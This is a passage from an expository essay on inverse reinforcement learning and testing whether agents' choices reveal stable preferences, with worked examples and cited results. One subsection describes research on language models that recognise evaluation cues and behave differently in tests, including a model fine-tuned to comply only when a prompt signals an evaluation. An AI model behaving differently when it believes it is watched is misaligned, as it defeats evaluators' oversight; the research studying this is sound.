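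Now suppose the door from A is blocked, so that an agent that tries to go through it stays in A, but an agent in B can still move to A. Under the true reward, an agent in B should stay, which is worth 10, because it could never return. Under the shaped reward, trying to leave A still gives 9, and the agent can now do this on every step, which is worth 90. The shaped reward therefore favors taking a reward of −10 to move from B to A and then pushing at the blocked door forever, which earns no true reward. Under the shaped reward, this is worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71, compared with 0 for staying in B.

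The shaped reward goes wrong because the agent receives it for attempting the trip, whether or not it arrives. In their 2021 conference paper *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that shaping is harmless in every environment if the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. Pushing at the blocked door would then give a reward of 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0, and the agent in B would stay there. But every attempt succeeded while the door was open, so the observer could not tell whether the reward of 9 was for attempting the trip or for arriving.

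Rawat and Rust describe the same danger for self-driving cars. A reward inferred from city traffic might reproduce city driving perfectly but fail on country roads, where the same actions have different consequences.

### Noise and the constant-ratio rule

Common IRL methods allow for noise by extending the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of actions. Under this rule, which machine learning researchers call softmax and economists call multinomial logit, the probability of action a in state s is

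π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/λ),

where λ is the amount of noise and the sum covers every action b available in s. The value of a state, which feeds back into Q, becomes V(s) = λ log Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/λ).

There are two accounts of where the noise comes from. Economists assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action has a passing attraction or drawback that only the agent can see. In much of machine learning, the agent instead gets a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce the same behaviour from the same reward, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about being unpredictable for its own sake. They also acknowledge that the distribution economists assume for these attractions and drawbacks is restrictive,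 and that its great advantage is that it makes the calculations easy.

That is a good reason to test it, and a test of IIA can do so. When we divide the probabilities of two actions in the same state, the sum cancels:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / λ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on any other action, so the ratio stays the same whatever other actions are available. This is the constant-ratio rule from the decoy experiments. If adding an action changes the ratio between two others, the agent is not a softmax maximizer, and an IRL method that assumes softmax is fitting the wrong model.

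To test IIA, the experimenter has to change the menu for one step only. With λ = 1 and the true reward, the agent in A goes through the door 66.5 percent of the time and stays 33.5 percent, a ratio of about 2. If a second, identical door appears for a single step, the ratio for the first door is still about 2, but if the second door is permanent, it falls to about 1.2. Softmax agents value having more actions to choose from, since any of them may turn out to be attractive at the time, so a permanent second door makes A more valuable and staying there less of a mistake. An experimenter who overlooked this would report that an agent violates IIA when it fits the model exactly.

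If an agent passes the test in every state, some set of Q values explains its choices in each state. The observer knows these values only up to a constant in each state, because adding the same number to every action's Q leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Shaping does this by lowering every Q value in state s by Φ(s). The shaped agent in the example has the same choice frequencies as the true one on every one-step menu, so both get the same result on every test that uses those menus. These tests only compare actions within a state, so the observer can't learn from them how much of an action's value comes immediately and how much comes later.

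Cao and colleagues show exactly how much stays open. If the observer knows the policy, γ, λ and the transition probabilities, then for any values V that we care to assign to the states, there is exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. This leaves one free number for each state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar reached essentially the same result for economic models in 2002.

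The formula works for any policy in which every action has a positive probability, however the agent came to behave that way. An observer who watches such an agent in one environment, with the same actions always available in each state, will therefore always find a reward that fits its behavior perfectly. The agent can't fail this test for having a reward function, just as Shah's twitching robot can't fail to maximize some utility function over histories.

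The simplest choice is to set every V to zero, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s), the logarithm of the action's observed frequency scaled by λ. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It treats the agent as liking each action for its own sake, and liking it more the more often the agent took it. In a new environment it predicts that the agent will keep choosing with the old frequencies, so it adds nothing to copying the policy. More data doesn't help to choose between rewards that produce the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards built from known features, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but its error measure ignores differences between rewards that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

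### What a second environment adds

The observer could make progress by, for example, blocking the door. The table gives the choice frequencies of a softmax agent with λ = 1 under three rewards: the true one, the shaped one, and the logarithm of the agent's choice frequencies when the door is open.

| Reward | Open door: leaves A | Open door: stays in B | Blocked door: pushes in A | Blocked door: stays in B |
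|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67% | 84% | 50% | 98% |
| Shaped | 67% | 84% | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of frequencies | 67% | 84% | 67% | 84% |

With the door open, the three are indistinguishable. When it is blocked, pushing and staying both leave the agent in A, so their frequencies can differ only if their immediate rewards do. An agent with the true reward does each half the time. Shaping would add 0.9 × (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) to the reward for pushing, so an even split is possible only if Φ(A) and Φ(B) are equal. In that case, shaping adds the same constant to every reward, which never affects behaviour.

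Cao and colleagues prove this in general. If an observer sees a softmax agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, either no single reward fits both or the one that fits is unique up to a constant. Observing both environments therefore lets the observer test whether a single reward fits, as well as estimate it. In the example, the even split in A determines the reward, and under that reward the agent should stay in B 98 percent of the time. If it stayed only half the time, no single reward could explain its behaviour in both environments.

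Observing behavior under two discount factors can serve the same purpose as observing it in two environments. Suppose the observer leaves the door open but finds a second agent that has the same reward and cares only about the present (γ = 0). The second agent would leave A half the time, because leaving and staying both give no immediate reward. Its indifference shows that the first agent leaves A because of later rewards.

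But some pairs of environments don't help. If the agent's actions had no influence on which state came next in either environment, an observer could never tell from its choices whether it preferred one state to another. Small differences between environments help very little. If the door jammed on 1 percent of attempts instead of all of them, the shaped reward for pushing would be too high by only 0.09 per step instead of 9, and an observer would need thousands of observations to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues describe the same problem as errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities carrying over into the reward.

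Much of this inference depends on the noise in the agent's choices. An observer can tell how much worse an action is from how often a softmax agent takes it, but can learn from an exact maximizer only which action is better. If the agent in the example were an exact maximizer, seeing it stay in B with the door blocked would rule out shaping with Φ(B) above about 1.23 (keeping Φ(A) at 0), but would not rule out any value between 0 and 1.23. The noise also fixes the scale of the rewards, because the observer is assumed to know λ. Doubling both λ and all the rewards would produce the same choices.

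An observer of exact maximizers needs more environments and some choice over them. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of environments identifies, up to scale and a constant, a reward that depends only on the state. Suppose the agent that always went to C likes A least, and the observer wants to know where B lies between A and C. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the observer can offer the agent a choice between going to B for good and a gamble that sends it to either C or A for good. Each choice halves the range of possible positions for B, so ten choices are enough to place it within about a thousandth of the distance from A to C.

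All these results assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. This assumption can fail, as it did with the starlings, whose preferences shifted when a decoy changed how much they ate. An observer who treated the two diets as two environments with one reward would have attributed the effect of hunger to something else. The observer must also assume that the agent knows how its environment works. An agent that hasn't noticed that the door is blocked will keep pushing 67 percent of the time, and the observer will conclude that the agent likes pushing.

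### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists can rarely change the environment they study, so they have usually removed the ambiguity by assuming part of the reward function. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust modelled when to replace a bus engine. Kang explains that the payoff from replacing the engine, which reflects the cost of a new one, was specified in the model rather than estimated. Magnac and Thesmar proved that if the observer knows γ, the transition probabilities and the reward for one such "anchor" action in every state, the policy determines all the other rewards.

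The calculation for the two places is short. With λ = 1, rearranging the formula that Cao and colleagues use gives

V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − log π(a | s).

Suppose the observer knows that staying in A and leaving B both have a reward of 0. Staying in A has a frequency of 0.335, so V(A) = 0.9V(A) + 1.09, which gives V(A) = 10.94. Leaving B has a frequency of 0.156, so V(B) = 0.9 × 10.94 + 1.86 = 11.70. With these values, the formula gives the correct rewards of 0 for going from A to B and 1 for staying in B.

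Suppose the observer assumes instead that staying put always gives zero reward. This assumption sounds just as reasonable, and the same steps give V(A) = 10.94 and V(B) = 1.70. The reward for going from A to B is then 9, and the reward for leaving B is −10. This is the shaped reward, which fits the data perfectly but makes the agent push at the blocked door.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences over actions in each state. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about new conditions. Both descriptions are correct, but Rawat and Rust's is more useful to anyone who plans to use the reward elsewhere. The choice of anchor doesn't affect how well the model fits, so checking the fit won't expose a wrong anchor.

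A different kind of assumption, that the reward depends only on the state, can sometimes be shown to be false from the agent's choices. The agent chooses B about twice as often as A when it is in A, and more than five times as often when it is in B. If its reward depended only on where it was, it would favour B equally strongly from either side of the door, because the same two destinations would be on offer, so no reward of this kind fits its choices.

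Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can be powerful where the assumption holds. Justin Fu and colleagues used it in adversarial IRL, a method that trains one network to represent the reward and another to absorb the shaping. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A policy trained with the inferred reward learned a new way to crawl, while one trained by a method that only matched the original behaviour failed completely. Kang shows that the method's guarantee also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, the states to be suitably connected, and the training to reach its exact optimum. Without these conditions, the shaping ambiguity returns.

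Some predictions can be made without any of this. If the door works as before but the agent now gets a known bonus for staying in A, the true and shaped rewards lead to the same new behaviour, because adding the same bonus to both leaves them related by the same Φ. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have identified classes of predictions that don't depend on how the ambiguity is resolved. An agent's response is often easier to predict when the reward for an action changes than when the action's effects change.

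### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations can be expensive, especially when they need a skilled human operator, while changing the environment may be cheap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who chooses an environment from a fixed set before each demonstration. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes how strongly the agent's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and picks the environment that should reveal most about what the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

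After the first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The guarantee extends to new environments, except for an error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this error.

One experiment used 100 mazes of 49 cells each, with randomly placed walls and three goals of different value. A version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as an observer who cycled through the mazes did after 100. The full method caught up with the version that skipped the first phase after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase may be longer than necessary.

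The method often selected mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are informative for the same reason as the blocked door. When a softmax agent can't reach a goal, it wanders evenly, which shows that it doesn't care about the cells it can reach. The observer can then conclude that the agent crosses those cells in other mazes only to get somewhere else.

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from ten varied environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured how much reward the agent would lose in the worst case.

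| Method | Worst-case loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice of environment, no first phase | 0.126 |
| Active choice, with first phase | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the environments | 0.196 |
| Copying the agent's actions in one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

IRL did worse than plain copying when both had only one environment to learn from. The two-place example shows how a reward can fit one environment perfectly and still be a worse guide to the next than copying. With the door blocked, copying the old frequencies keeps the agent in B 84 percent of the time, while the shaped reward makes it leave almost at once.

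The demonstrators in these experiments were simulated softmax agents. Each had a single fixed reward, a weighted sum of features, and the observer knew both the features and the amount of noise. The results therefore show how efficiently an observer can recover a reward that exists by choosing environments well. With a real animal or person, the observer would first have to check that one reward fits the behaviour in several environments. The same set of demonstrations could be used for this check, provided that some were not used to estimate the reward.

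## Separating what an agent values from how it decides

The IRL results so far assumed that the observer knows the agent's decision rule. With a real person or animal, the observer has to infer both the decision rule and the reward from the same behaviour. This creates an ambiguity that observing the agent in more environments cannot remove.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a decision rule p. The decision rule contains all the agent's skill, noise and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

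### Three agents with the same choices

The steady agent from the first table of fruit choices takes the apple whenever it is available, and otherwise chooses the banana over the cherry. At least three different agents would make these choices.

| Agent | Value of apple, banana, cherry | Decision rule | What would serve its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 3, 2, 1 | take the option with the highest value | giving it the apple |
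| Minimizer | −3, −2, −1 | take the option with the lowest value | giving it the cherry |
| Rule-follower | none | take the apple if there is one, otherwise the banana, otherwise the cherry | nothing, because it has no values |

Noisy and biased agents also have counterparts that behave identically but have the opposite reward. For any decision rule p, we can define a reversed rule that negates the reward and then applies p. Given −R, the reversed rule produces p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. A softmax agent with reward R therefore chooses actions with the same frequencies as an agent that has reward −R and takes worse actions more often than better ones.

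Alpha, beta, GARP, stochastic transitivity and the constant-ratio rule are conditions on choices. The three agents make the same choices, so they pass or fail every such test together. A decoy that shifts the maximizer's choices also shifts those of the corresponding minimizer and rule-follower by the same amount. A more powerful test would be harder for a random chooser to pass, but it could not distinguish these three agents.

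In the example with two places and a door, blocking the door revealed that a reward had fitted the agent's behaviour only because of potential shaping. No change of environment can distinguish the maximizer from the minimizer, because both respond in the same way. A change might expose a rule-follower with a short rule. If it always turns left, it will walk into a new wall where a maximizer would take the detour. But the rule could also include the detour, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a policy that covers every situation the agent could face.

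### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some decision rule produces that policy from that reward. One such rule ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For example, the fruit chooser might love cherries but be very bad at getting them. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the decision rule.

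This is a "no free lunch" result, the usual name for theorems that no method of inference works without assumptions, and it matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper must give the agent either the apple or the cherry, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the helper always gives the apple, it may lose 2, since the apple could be worth −1 and the cherry 1. Flipping a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can improve on this, because whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the largest possible loss.

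### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that this preference doesn't help separate an agent's values from how it decides, even though the hypothesis that an agent loves cherries and systematically avoids them seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair of values and decision procedure by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair.

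1. Any pair that fits the policy can also generate it, by running the decision rule on the reward. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a rule that ignores the reward and follows the policy. Another combines a reward like that of Shah's twitching robot, 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise, with a greedy rule that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both parts of the greedy pair gives one more.
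3. These degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the rule and the reward of a sensible pair adds only two minus signs. A sensible reward and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

If the shortest program for a chess player's policy searches for moves that lead to checkmate, the decision rule in the zero-reward pair contains that same search, so it doesn't need an enormous table of actions. The aim of checkmate is then part of the decision rule instead of the reward. Program length can't show where to separate the two.

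The four steps leave open whether the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is in the human case. A sensible pair has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such effect and settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible pair only ties with the degenerate ones on simplicity.

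The proof also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is a single character. Changing languages alters every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations in the four steps are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, since the greedy rule is just a loop that finds the largest number. A language that made the sensible pair especially short would build in an assumption about human rationality, and the observer would need a reason to trust that assumption.

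Simplicity still can't separate an agent's values from its decision rule if we count running time as well as program length. The pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower because it has to compute the policy again for every available action, but it can run as fast if the decision rule may inspect the program that computes the reward.

### How wrong the assumed rule can be

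An observer therefore has to assume a decision rule, and the assumption will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an agent can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

Their positive result concerns a version of softmax in which the agent judges each action as though it will make no mistakes afterwards. Suppose the observer assumes this rule, but the agent errs in some other way. The inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often (equally often if several are tied). For example, suppose the agent that can move between A and B makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time in both places. The observer will infer that each mistake loses the agent about 2.2 in reward, the natural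 logarithm of 9. In fact, staying in A loses 0.9 and leaving B loses 1.9. The observer gets the losses wrong but correctly concludes that the agent should go to B and stay there.

An observer can correctly infer the whole ranking of policies, including the bad ones, only if the agent follows the assumed softmax rule exactly, though the observer may be wrong about the amount of noise. An observer who assumes exact maximization treats every action the agent takes as one of the best, so any departure from exact maximization can lead the observer to infer the wrong optimal policy.

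The guarantee for softmax also assumes that the observer knows how the agent discounts later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes the guarantee in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one. A tiny error about how the environment works has the same effect.

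This can happen with the two places. Suppose the agent maximizes exactly with a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The agent goes to B and stays there, so the observer infers the reward in the last column.

| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | −180 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 21 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 200 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 21/0.1 = 210 under the inferred reward and leaving is worth at most 208.1, so the inferred reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. With the agent's real discount factor of 0.89, staying is worth 21/0.11 = 190.9 and leaving is worth 200. The best policy under the inferred reward is then to leave B and remain in A, the opposite of what the agent does.

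This is a worst case, because the observer could equally have inferred the true reward, and a method that favours small rewards would have done so. The misleading reward also has to be more extreme when the error in the discount factor is smaller. An error of 0.001 would require shaping about ten times as large as an error of 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, if the true reward is among those that remain. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that economists can estimate the discount factor itself under certain restrictions on the reward. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong decision rules led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate rules reduced them.

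Agents that are still learning are another source of error. Simulations in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested an observer who wrongly assumed that a learning agent had a fixed policy. The observer's confidence in the true reward barely rose above 4 percent, compared with at least 20 percent when the observer modelled the learning, even with a somewhat inaccurate learning parameter.

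### A gym membership

The standard decision rules also assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each step of delay. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home at any point gives 0.

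Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After buying, exercise is the next step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Now going home is better. An agent with this reward might do any of three things:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent makes the same plan but doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it buys the membership and goes home.
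- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership.

An observer who assumed exact maximization with exponential discounting would infer that the naïve agent enjoys buying memberships, since it gets nothing else for its money. The observer would also infer that the sophisticated agent does not value the benefits of exercise enough to pay for them.

Knowing how the agent discounts, and which of the three kinds it is, doesn't fully solve this problem. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of these agents in tasks that always end. In almost any such task, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. With weights of 1/(1 + t), this holds for every exponential discount factor except ½. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes an agent reverse its plans,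 so an adviser might want to know what the person would do under it. The adviser may not be able to learn this from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and the right decision rule.

### Agents that can recognize a test

All these results assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption for language models, which may recognize an evaluation from cues such as the format of the prompts. Two models with different objectives might then behave identically throughout the evaluation and differently elsewhere. If so, evaluators can't tell from the results which objective a model has.

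The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, namely that such pairs of models exist, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B. It complied when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked the signal.

Unlike a minimizer, a model that behaves differently when tested can be detected by observing it outside tests. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less the cues reveal about whether the model is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use, and that it can't differ at all if they reveal nothing. A series of 25 artificial budgets doesn't look much like ordinary use, so a good score on a consistency test may only describe how the model chooses when it sees that kind of problem.

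### Is the minimizer a real possibility?

The minimizer may seem to differ from a maximizer only in notation. Engineers train neural networks by minimizing a loss, but they could equally call the negative of that loss a reward and maximize it. On the "as if" reading of utility, the maximizer and the minimizer are the same agent described in two ways.

They differ only if the reward represents something beyond its role in choice, such as what the agent would be glad to get. Armstrong and Mindermann need this because they want a reward that a helper could pursue on the agent's behalf. Everyday versions of their problem are common. Someone who buys a gym membership and never goes may value fitness but lack resolve, or may just like being a member. A helpful friend would encourage them to go in the first case and leave them alone in the second.

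People usually manage to tell these cases apart, and they often agree about one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They may work well between people, who can partly judge others by comparison with themselves. Agreement about what a worm or a language model wants is weaker evidence, because the observers may all be making the same mistake.

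### Assuming some competence

We can rule out the minimizer, which always takes the action it values least, with the modest assumption that an agent is competent enough to take its best action more often than any other. Under this assumption, Skalse and Abate's positive result shows that an observer who models the agent's choices as softmax can find the right optimal policy.

But this doesn't show that the agent has a reward. If nothing matters to the rule-follower, all its actions are equally good, so it can't make a mistake and counts as perfectly competent. To exclude this possibility, the observer has to assume that agents choose equally good actions equally often, as in Skalse and Abate's condition. Any agent with a regular habit must then have a reward, but only because the observer has assumed that indifferent agents have no habits.

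Competence is an assumption used to interpret choices, not separate evidence. An observer could support it with tasks where the agent's goal is known independently of its choices, for instance because the experimenter set the goal and the agent had good reason to adopt it. The observer would still need to show that the agent is as competent when pursuing its own goals.

Weaker kinds of competence reveal less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that eventually do about as well, on average, as the best fixed policy. An observer can in general learn only which action such an agent prefers in each state, because the agent gradually stops taking the other actions and needn't show how it ranks them. Stronger assumptions such as softmax allow the observer to estimate the whole reward, but softmax requires the agent to know the exact value of every action.

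### Evidence beyond choice

An agent's answers to questions about what it wants are part of its behavior, so a policy that covers every situation already includes them. The minimizer and the maximizer would both say that they like apples. Verbal reports help only if the agent knows what it values and reports it honestly. To support that assumption, an observer would have to show that the agent's reports are accurate where there is another way to check them. Even sincere reports can be unstable, since the order of survey questions can change what people say they value.

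Agents with identical policies can work differently inside, so neural recordings and a language model's internal activity can provide evidence that choices can't. To show that an agent uses a reward, a researcher would have to find a quantity that tracks the value of each option before the choice, and show that changing it changes the agent's choices in the predicted direction, including in new tasks. If a researcher lowered the maximizer's stored value for apples, it would begin to pass them over on every menu, whereas the rule-follower has no stored value to lower. Katzen and colleagues looked for a quantity that tracked value in only one pair of the worms' neurons and did not find it there.

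It may still be hard to tell what an internal quantity represents. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob could beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. Economists usually rule out this ambiguity by assuming that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities.

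If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons aren't labelled. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar point about language models, where it remains an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a stable objective and not a shortcut that works only in certain contexts.

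For an artificial system, a developer may also know how training produced the policy, which is evidence beyond the system's choices. This could expose a model trained to comply only when it sees a certain signal, even if the model passed every test that contained the signal. But the trained system may not value the reward it was trained on. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem about evolution. They point out that many human biases might look sensible if we assumed that people's goals matched what evolution selected for, but people's goals are different. A developer would have to show that the system pursues the training reward itself, and not something that was merely correlated with it during training. The developer could test the system in situations where these two goals would lead to different choices, but interpreting those choices would still require some assumption about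 the system's decision rule.

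## What a failed test establishes

If an agent's choices violate GARP, no utility function in which more is better could have produced all of them. This follows from Afriat's theorem, and no further data can change it. But the theorem applies to the choices as the experimenter recorded and described them. To conclude that the agent has no stable values, we would also have to assume that the description is accurate, that the agent's state stayed the same during the test, and that the test's other assumptions hold. This is an example of what philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is false, but not which one.

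| Assumption | How a breach can look like inconsistency | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's state is stable | a bird eats more under one menu and then chooses differently | vary food separately from the menu |
| The description includes what matters to the agent | a polite guest leaves the last apple | vary the suspected feature alone |
| More is better | a shopper who has had enough leaves money unspent | offer two bundles, one of which simply contains more |
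| Errors follow the assumed noise model | occasional slips form a cycle | ask the same question twice |
| The agent can rank every pair | an agent that must choose picks either option | allow ties, then improve one option slightly |
| The ranking is transitive | a cycle survives all the other checks | repeat the whole triple in one sitting |

If a test fails only because the agent's state changed, an observer can include the state in the description of the options and continue inferring the agent's values. If it fails because the agent's ranking is intransitive, no single utility function can represent that ranking.

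### Finding the assumption that failed

Sometimes the recorded choices don't reflect preferences at all. Pairwise tests with mice often use a T-shaped maze with a different drink at the end of each arm. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In the maze, the same mice went to both arms equally often and hardly drank anything. A consistency test on those visits would have measured how the mice explored the maze rather than which drink they preferred.

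A change of state can also affect how carefully an agent chooses. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* compared monkeys' food choices when the monkeys were sated, somewhat hungry and hungry. One monkey, Ada, produced several cycles when sated. She faced each pair only twice, and an indifferent monkey would by chance pick the same food both times in half of all pairs, so these cycles may not reflect stable preferences. A full monkey has little reason to choose carefully, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues explained the choices of their well-fed starlings in the same way.

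Violations can shrink when the experimenter allows for error. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, tested whether the intransitivity others had reported for money gambles also affects how people value states of health. Their design accounted for decision errors, and they found no substantial or systematic violations.

Cycles may also arise because a test forces a choice. In one experiment in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could answer that two were equally important. With three answers to each question, a triple has 27 possible patterns, of which 14 are intransitive. Random answers would violate transitivity about half the time, but the students did so in only 4 percent of triples on average, and 55 of them never did. Someone who can't compare two motives could still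 answer "equally important", so the experiment supports transitivity better than it supports completeness.

Different kinds of test check different assumptions. Katzen and colleagues point out that choices between pairs of items involve no amounts, so they can't test whether more is better. If an agent's pairwise choices are transitive but its purchases violate GARP, it is reasonable to suspect that this assumption is false for that agent.

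An experimenter can also add assumptions one at a time and see where the agent's score drops. Dembo and colleagues did this with tickets whose odds were partly unknown, and they give a pattern of two purchases that pinpoints a failure. In this pattern, ticket 2 is the one with the known chance of one third.

| Occasion | Prices of tickets 1, 2, 3 | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost on the other occasion |
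|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 11 | 13 |

On each occasion, the agent could not afford the bundle it bought on the other, so the record satisfies GARP. But on the first occasion it bought more of ticket 2 than of ticket 1, even though ticket 1 was cheaper. If the two tickets were equally likely to pay, swapping their quantities would have given an equally good gamble for one coin less. The agent must therefore think that ticket 1's chance of paying is below one third. The second purchase implies the same about ticket 3, but the chances of tickets 1 and 3 must add up to two thirds. So some utility function fits the record, but none that combines a preference for better gambles with a single set of probabilities.

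Among the 154 participants, 68 percent had consistency scores above 0.9 when the utility function only had to respect the known odds and treat the two uncertain tickets alike. The share fell to 45 percent when Dembo and colleagues also required all three tickets to be equally likely, and to 29 percent when they required expected utility. At the 0.9 threshold, the assumption about beliefs accounts for more of the failures than expected utility does.

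### One objective, inconsistent choices

Even an agent that pursues a single objective perfectly can fail a consistency test. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and IIA. In their model, the violations arise because the foods available now help predict what will be available soon.

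A simpler model with made-up numbers shows how this works. A forager has ten minutes. It eats one fruit from the menu and spends the remaining time searching for other food. A fig supplies 13 units of energy and takes 4 minutes to eat, a plum supplies 11 and takes 2, and a berry supplies 7 and takes 1. Berries grow only when food is plentiful, so searching brings in 3 units a minute when there are berries and half a unit a minute when there are none. Without berries, a forager that eats a fig has 6 minutes left to search and gets 13 + 6 × 0.5 = 16 units in total. The other totals work the same way.

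| Menu | Food supply | Total with fig | Total with plum | Total with berry | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fig, plum | scarce | 16 | 15 | – | fig |
| plum, berry | plentiful | – | 35 | 34 | plum |
| fig, berry | plentiful | 31 | – | 34 | berry |
| fig, plum, berry | plentiful | 31 | 35 | 34 | plum |

The forager takes the fig over the plum, the plum over the berry and the berry over the fig, so its choices form a cycle. They also violate alpha, because it takes the plum when all three fruits are available but the fig once the berry is gone. Yet every choice gets it as much food as possible. Berries are a sign that time is valuable, so their presence is a reason to avoid the fig, which is slow to eat, even when the forager doesn't eat the berry.

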